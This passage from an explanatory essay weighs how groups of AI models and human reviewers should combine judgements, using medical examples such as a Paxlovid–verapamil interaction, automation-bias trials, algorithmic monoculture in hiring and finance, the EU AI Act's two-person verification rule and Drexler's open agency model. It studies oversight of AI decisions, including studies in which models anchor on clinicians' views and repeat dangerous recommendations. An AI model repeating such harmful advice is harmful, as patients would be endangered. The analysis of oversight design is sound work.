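Discussion is more promising when participants have different information, because a vote cannot combine it. Pappu and colleagues divided the hidden facts about their election candidates among four models. When the models could identify who had information about which candidate, their average error was 3.8, compared with 2.6 for one model that had all the facts, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they couldn't, it was 5.0. On the moon task, however, teams with divided information had almost twice the error of a fully informed model, even when they could identify who had which information.

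Ferreira and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies of AI debate, led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton, as part of a line of research in which debate succeeds most clearly when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Typically, two models that have read a text argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who hasn't read it. The debaters can give the judge information that the judge couldn't get by rethinking the question.

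### One right judge out of five

Suppose five judges have to say whether a patient on verapamil can safely take Paxlovid. Four know of no interaction. The fifth knows how the ritonavir in Paxlovid affects verapamil, and anyone can look this effect up.

| Procedure | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| They vote separately | 4 | 1 |
| They see the result and vote again | 5 | 0 |
| They examine the fifth judge's reason and vote again | 1 | 4 |

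The first two procedures give the same wrong answer, but only the first leaves a warning that someone might follow up. In the second, the warning disappears because the fifth judge assumes that four colleagues can't all be wrong.

The third result assumes that three of the four change their minds, though two would be enough for a majority. If each of the four independently has a 70% chance of accepting the reason after looking it up, the group reaches the right answer 92% of the time.

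A lone objector can also be wrong. If each of the others has a 20% chance of accepting a false reason after checking it, a mistaken objector will mislead the group 18% of the time. In that case, considering the reason is worthwhile if lone objectors are right more than about one time in six. But if nobody can check the reason, and false reasons are as persuasive as true ones, lone objectors have to be right more than half the time for this to be worthwhile. This is why discussion works better on questions where people can demonstrate the answer.

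### Private answers first, then reasons

A group can get much of the benefit of discussion without losing its independent judgements if it does things in this order:

1. Each member privately writes down an answer, the reasons for it and any relevant facts that the others may not know.
2. The members exchange facts and reasons before they reveal their answers.
3. They check whatever they can against an outside source.
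4. Each member privately answers again.
5. The group passes on both sets of answers, with the reasons of anyone who still disagrees.

Nobody in these studies tested the whole sequence, but there is evidence for most of its parts. Private first answers preserve the range of opinion that narrowed in Zurich. They are not enough, because Stasser and Titus's students also recorded their preferences privately and then mostly discussed what everyone knew. The second step is therefore to ask for facts that only one person has, which were the ones that improved decisions in Winquist and Larson's groups. This also means that members learn later which answer is winning.

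A more formal procedure can help with this step. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using an advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely. In the election task, the AI teams did better when members were told who knew what. Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that one exchange may be enough.

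Keeping the first answers has other uses. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's estimate by accounting for how strongly each member resists the others' influence, which requires knowing what they thought beforehand. The first answers are also the right ones for measuring error correlation, because answers given after a discussion mix members' own mistakes with those they picked up from each other.

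Recording a dissent doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, as the Energy Department's experts found when they objected to the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes. Someone is more likely to act on it if the record includes a reason that the person making the decision can check. A note that reads only "one judge disagreed" is easy to ignore. If it adds that ritonavir slows the enzyme that breaks down verapamil, the decision-maker can look that up in a minute.

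## Relying on one integrator when errors are costly

Recording dissents and looking up the reasons behind them take time in every case. An organisation could avoid most of this work by relying on one integrator. Whether it should do so depends on how often the integrator is wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and who else would notice it.

### The case for one integrator

A reviewer who is much less accurate than the integrator, as physicians were in Microsoft's comparison, will usually be wrong when the two disagree. Physicians may also do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 74% for physicians without GPT-4, 76% for physicians with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two later trials in which AI improved physicians'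 scores, but physicians with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

An integrator may also notice when specialists miss conflicts between their fields. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and an integrator with moderate knowledge of all ten could consider every pair. This advantage is plausible, but the medical trials did not measure it.

People also lose information when they pass work to one another. If each handover preserves 95% of the relevant facts, five handovers preserve about 77%. The students in Stasser and Titus's study lost information even while sitting in the same room. An integrator that reads the whole record can overlook a fact, but it doesn't depend on colleagues to pass facts on.

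A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening suggests that human checking can be reduced without missing more cancers. According to Sánchez, the trial compared AI-supported reading with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Among about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, a sign of missed cases, were no more common with AI. Because radiologists still took part, the trial supports replacing some human second readings with AI but does not show that AI could read mammograms alone.

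### Errors that repeat

The case for separate reviewers is strongest for systematic errors. Suppose an integrator wrongly tells 100 patients who take both Paxlovid and verapamil that the drugs do not interact. A second model with the same error would approve the advice in all 100 cases. If a different pharmacist reviews each case instead, and each has only a 5% chance of noticing the problem, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them will.

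Even weak reviewers can therefore be valuable, as long as they don't all share the integrator's mistake and somebody follows up the first objection. If the pharmacist corrects only one prescription, the other 99 patients are still in danger, but if the objection reaches the people who maintain the integrator, one correction can protect everyone. This is also an advantage of having a single integrator, since correcting a thousand separate doctors would be much harder.

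Frequent errors can go unrecognised when nobody adds up the individual cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not easily have discovered this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

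### One decision and two possible reviewers

Consider an integrator that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment is safe, and is wrong 5% of the time. Its owner can add a second model that is equally accurate but makes similar mistakes, or a human specialist who is less accurate but makes different ones. The formula for two judges gives the following results:

| | Second model | Human specialist |
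|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's error rate | 5% | 15% |
| Error correlation with the integrator | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| The two disagree | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Disagreements in which the integrator is right | 50% | 80% |

The specialist exposes 69% of the integrator's errors and the second model only 48%. But the specialist also disagrees with the integrator more than three times as often as the second model does, usually because the specialist is wrong.

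To choose between them, let L be the cost of a wrong decision, D the cost of resolving a disagreement, and e the chance of resolving it wrongly. The expected cost per decision is

(share of undetected errors) × L + (share of disagreements) × (D + e × L)

If resolving a disagreement costs $50 and always gives the right answer, the costs per decision are:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Integrator alone | With the second model | With the specialist |
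|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2.50 | $3.69 | $9.24 |
| $200 | $10.00 | $7.63 | $11.53 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $265 | $161 |

The integrator alone is cheapest if a wrong decision costs less than $100, and the specialist is the best choice if a wrong decision costs more than about $560. These figures leave out the cost of the review. If the specialist charges $20 per case and the second model costs almost nothing, the specialist is worthwhile only when a wrong decision costs more than about $2,400.

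The comparison so far has assumed that every disagreement is settled correctly. If whoever settles disagreements is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate is 2.9% with the second model and 2.4% with the specialist. If they are wrong 10% of the time, the rates are 3.1% and 3.2%. Once more than about 9% of disagreements are settled wrongly, the specialist's review leaves more errors than the second model's, however serious those errors are. Someone who always sides with the integrator settles about 20% of its disagreements with the specialist wrongly, and the review then changes nothing.

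The choice also depends on how correlated the specialist's errors are with the integrator's. A correlation of 0.1 between a person and a model may be optimistic, since the data from Zöller and colleagues imply about 0.3 for physicians and older models. At 0.3, the specialist and the integrator are both wrong in 3.1% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the second model and the integrator. The specialist leaves fewer undetected errors than the second model only if the correlation is below about 0.24.

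### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

A reviewer who sees the integrator's answer may adopt its mistakes. Suppose the specialist in this example gives in to the integrator in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The share of undetected errors then rises from 1.5% to 3.3%, even though the specialist's knowledge hasn't changed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These drops combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones. Also, 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than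 with systems in clinical use. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but those errors are the cases in which a second reader is most useful.

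Seeing the AI's answer first can nevertheless improve decisions on average. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on complex cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. One group used the AI from the start, and the other wrote down its own answers before consulting it. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they used it first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but the group that used the AI first did 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%.

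If the AI is right more often than the clinicians, deferring to it helps more often than it hurts. A hospital that wants the best average answer may therefore want its doctors to defer. But finding the AI's mistakes requires knowing what the doctors would have thought without it, and asking for their answers before they see the AI's provides that record. In the trial, this record also showed that the AI's advice raised scores on diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases, lowered them in 12 and left them unchanged in 83.

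A clinician's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but found signs that it was anchoring on that answer anyway. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The model's list of diagnoses shared at least three items with an expert clinician's list in 65.8% of runs before the model saw the clinician's view, and in 93.5% afterwards.

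When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, but Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed, so the effect depends heavily on the model. The models also repeated some of the clinician's dangerous recommendations. Keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal ones from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped. A simpler precaution is to get the AI's opinion before showing it the clinician's.

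*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld inaccurate predictions and told clinicians that the model had deferred to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but increased false negatives. Withholding bad advice would be harder in practice, because a real system would have to guess which of its predictions were inaccurate.

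*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. People may behave differently with real patients. In one real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians could still have occasionally adopted a serious mistake from the chatbot, which would barely affect a comparison of all their notes.

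### Whether reviewers lose their skills

People who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. If the specialist's error rate in the decision example rose from 15% to 25%, undetected errors would rise from 1.5% to 2.2%, and disagreements would rise from 16.9% to 25.6%, making the review more work.

The evidence for such a loss is mixed. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. When they worked without AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection to 22.4% in the three months after. A different mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

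A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. The seven inexperienced endoscopists improved while they had AI but showed no significant lasting gain or loss.

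These results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial's results are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23% among experienced endoscopists. Also, the Polish doctors' clinics were still routinely using AI when researchers measured the doctors' unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. An organisation that depends on human reviewers could regularly test them without AI, including on cases the AI gets wrong.

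### When many institutions use the same integrator

When many organisations use the same integrator, its errors affect them all at once. The decision example leaves this out because it treats each organisation separately. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of adopting a dangerous dosing rule. If they choose their rules independently, an average of one hospital a year adopts a dangerous rule, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all follow one integrator with the same 1% chance of error, the average is unchanged, but about once a century all 100 adopt the dangerous rule in the same year. Patients who then sought a second opinion at another of these hospitals would get the same bad advice.

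A shared integrator might still be safer if the hospitals pooled their resources to test it. Cutting its chance of error from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the average harm tenfold. But the remaining failures would still happen everywhere at once, which matters most when the hospitals would otherwise rely on one another for help.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, named after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can reduce the average quality of decisions even without a shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The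 firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

For example, suppose that one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A firm's own evaluator recognises the outstanding candidate half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random. The algorithm recognises the candidate 70% of the time and otherwise ranks at random too. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then:

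| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other one does. But when both use it, each has a 45.0% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, slightly less than the 45.8% if both had kept their own evaluators. If the algorithm fails to recognise that candidate, the firm that hires second has to use the same bad ranking, whereas a separate evaluator might have recognised them.

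Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap exists under two conditions, however accurate the firms' own evaluators are. The firm that hires second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and it must benefit when the first firm ranks less accurately. Even then, the trap exists only at some levels of the algorithm's accuracy. In this example, both firms would gain from sharing an algorithm that recognised the candidate more than 75% of the time.

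Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the analysis to many firms and find that applicants can gain from monoculture on average. When firms share an algorithm, an applicant who impresses one firm impresses them all and can choose the job they like best. If firms evaluate separately, an applicant needs to impress only one of them to get a job, but it may not be the job they wanted. The number of jobs is fixed, so in this model monoculture changes who is left unemployed but not how many, because a strong applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates is underrated by every firm. When many firms evaluate separately and their errors are rarely extreme, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants.

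Kim and colleagues tested these predictions with 20 language models, which rated 60 résumés for 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have gotten none.

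The rate of exclusion doesn't by itself show whether the models made mistakes, because some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. Twenty firms with perfect judgement would all interview the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%, and 20 firms that shared one terrible model would also exclude 75%.

In a second simulation, firms competed for applicants, and the researchers compared the outcomes with human ratings under five arrangements: one shared model, different models from one company, the latest model from each of several companies, models picked at random, and random rankings. Of the four arrangements with language models, a single shared model was worst for firms and the latest models were best. The latest models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly picked models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants who found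 jobs liked them most, on average, when all firms shared one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job with a shared model but multiplied it by about seven with random rankings, where each application had an independent chance of success.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the overall welfare loss from monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave. In medicine, unlike hiring, one hospital's correct choice of dose doesn't prevent another from making the same choice, so sharing a more accurate model lowers the average error rate. The stronger objections to a shared medical integrator are that it can fail everywhere at once and that it takes away patients' second opinions.

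Finance is more exposed to simultaneous mistakes. A bank that misjudges its loans can usually sell assets to raise cash, but if many banks make the same mistake, they may all have to sell at once and drive down prices. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who compared lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit to a monoculture that failed when the economy changed. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. It also identified dependence on a few AI suppliers as a vulnerability.

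### A legal requirement for two people

Under *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely, for example from their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can be especially harmful in these areas.

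The rule is not yet in force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for this category of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the necessary technical standards were late.

The Act requires two people to verify a match separately, but their errors may not be independent. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. They may also compare the same two photographs of people who look alike. If two people each accept 10% of false matches and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of false matches would be accepted by both.

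Article 14 also requires systems to enable their overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Article 14 doesn't require people to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. US nuclear regulators go further by requiring applicants to justify the independence of a diverse backup.

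### Separating proposals, criticism and decisions

An organisation could use broad AI models without letting any one of them control the whole decision. Drexler proposes this for complex and consequential tasks in *The Open Agency Model*. Some models would suggest plans, others would criticise those plans, and people would choose which plan to carry out. Drexler calls this an open agency, in contrast to a single opaque agent that plans and acts by itself.

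For the patient on verapamil, one model could propose Paxlovid, a second could look for reasons against it, and a doctor could decide after reading both. Both models could still know medicine broadly, so they would keep the integrator's ability to notice conflicts between fields. The doctor would also see alternatives and objections that a single recommendation might leave out.

Separate roles do not ensure independent errors, though. If the same model proposes an answer and criticises it, it may miss the interaction both times. Microsoft's medical panel has the same weakness. An external source, such as an interaction database, would be a better check for this question.

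Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on *The Open Agency Model*, is that a system can drift in a bad direction even if all its parts are well behaved, as a corporation of good people sometimes does. The commenter also doubts that a system with many parts is necessarily easy to redirect, since large organisations often resist changes to their goals. Drexler acknowledges that preventing catastrophe may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

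The arrangement also takes longer and depends on people making good decisions. In the earlier example, the specialist was a better critic than the second model only if whoever settled the disagreements got at least 91% of them right. An open agency gives that job to people, who may have to choose between plans they can't evaluate without the models' help.
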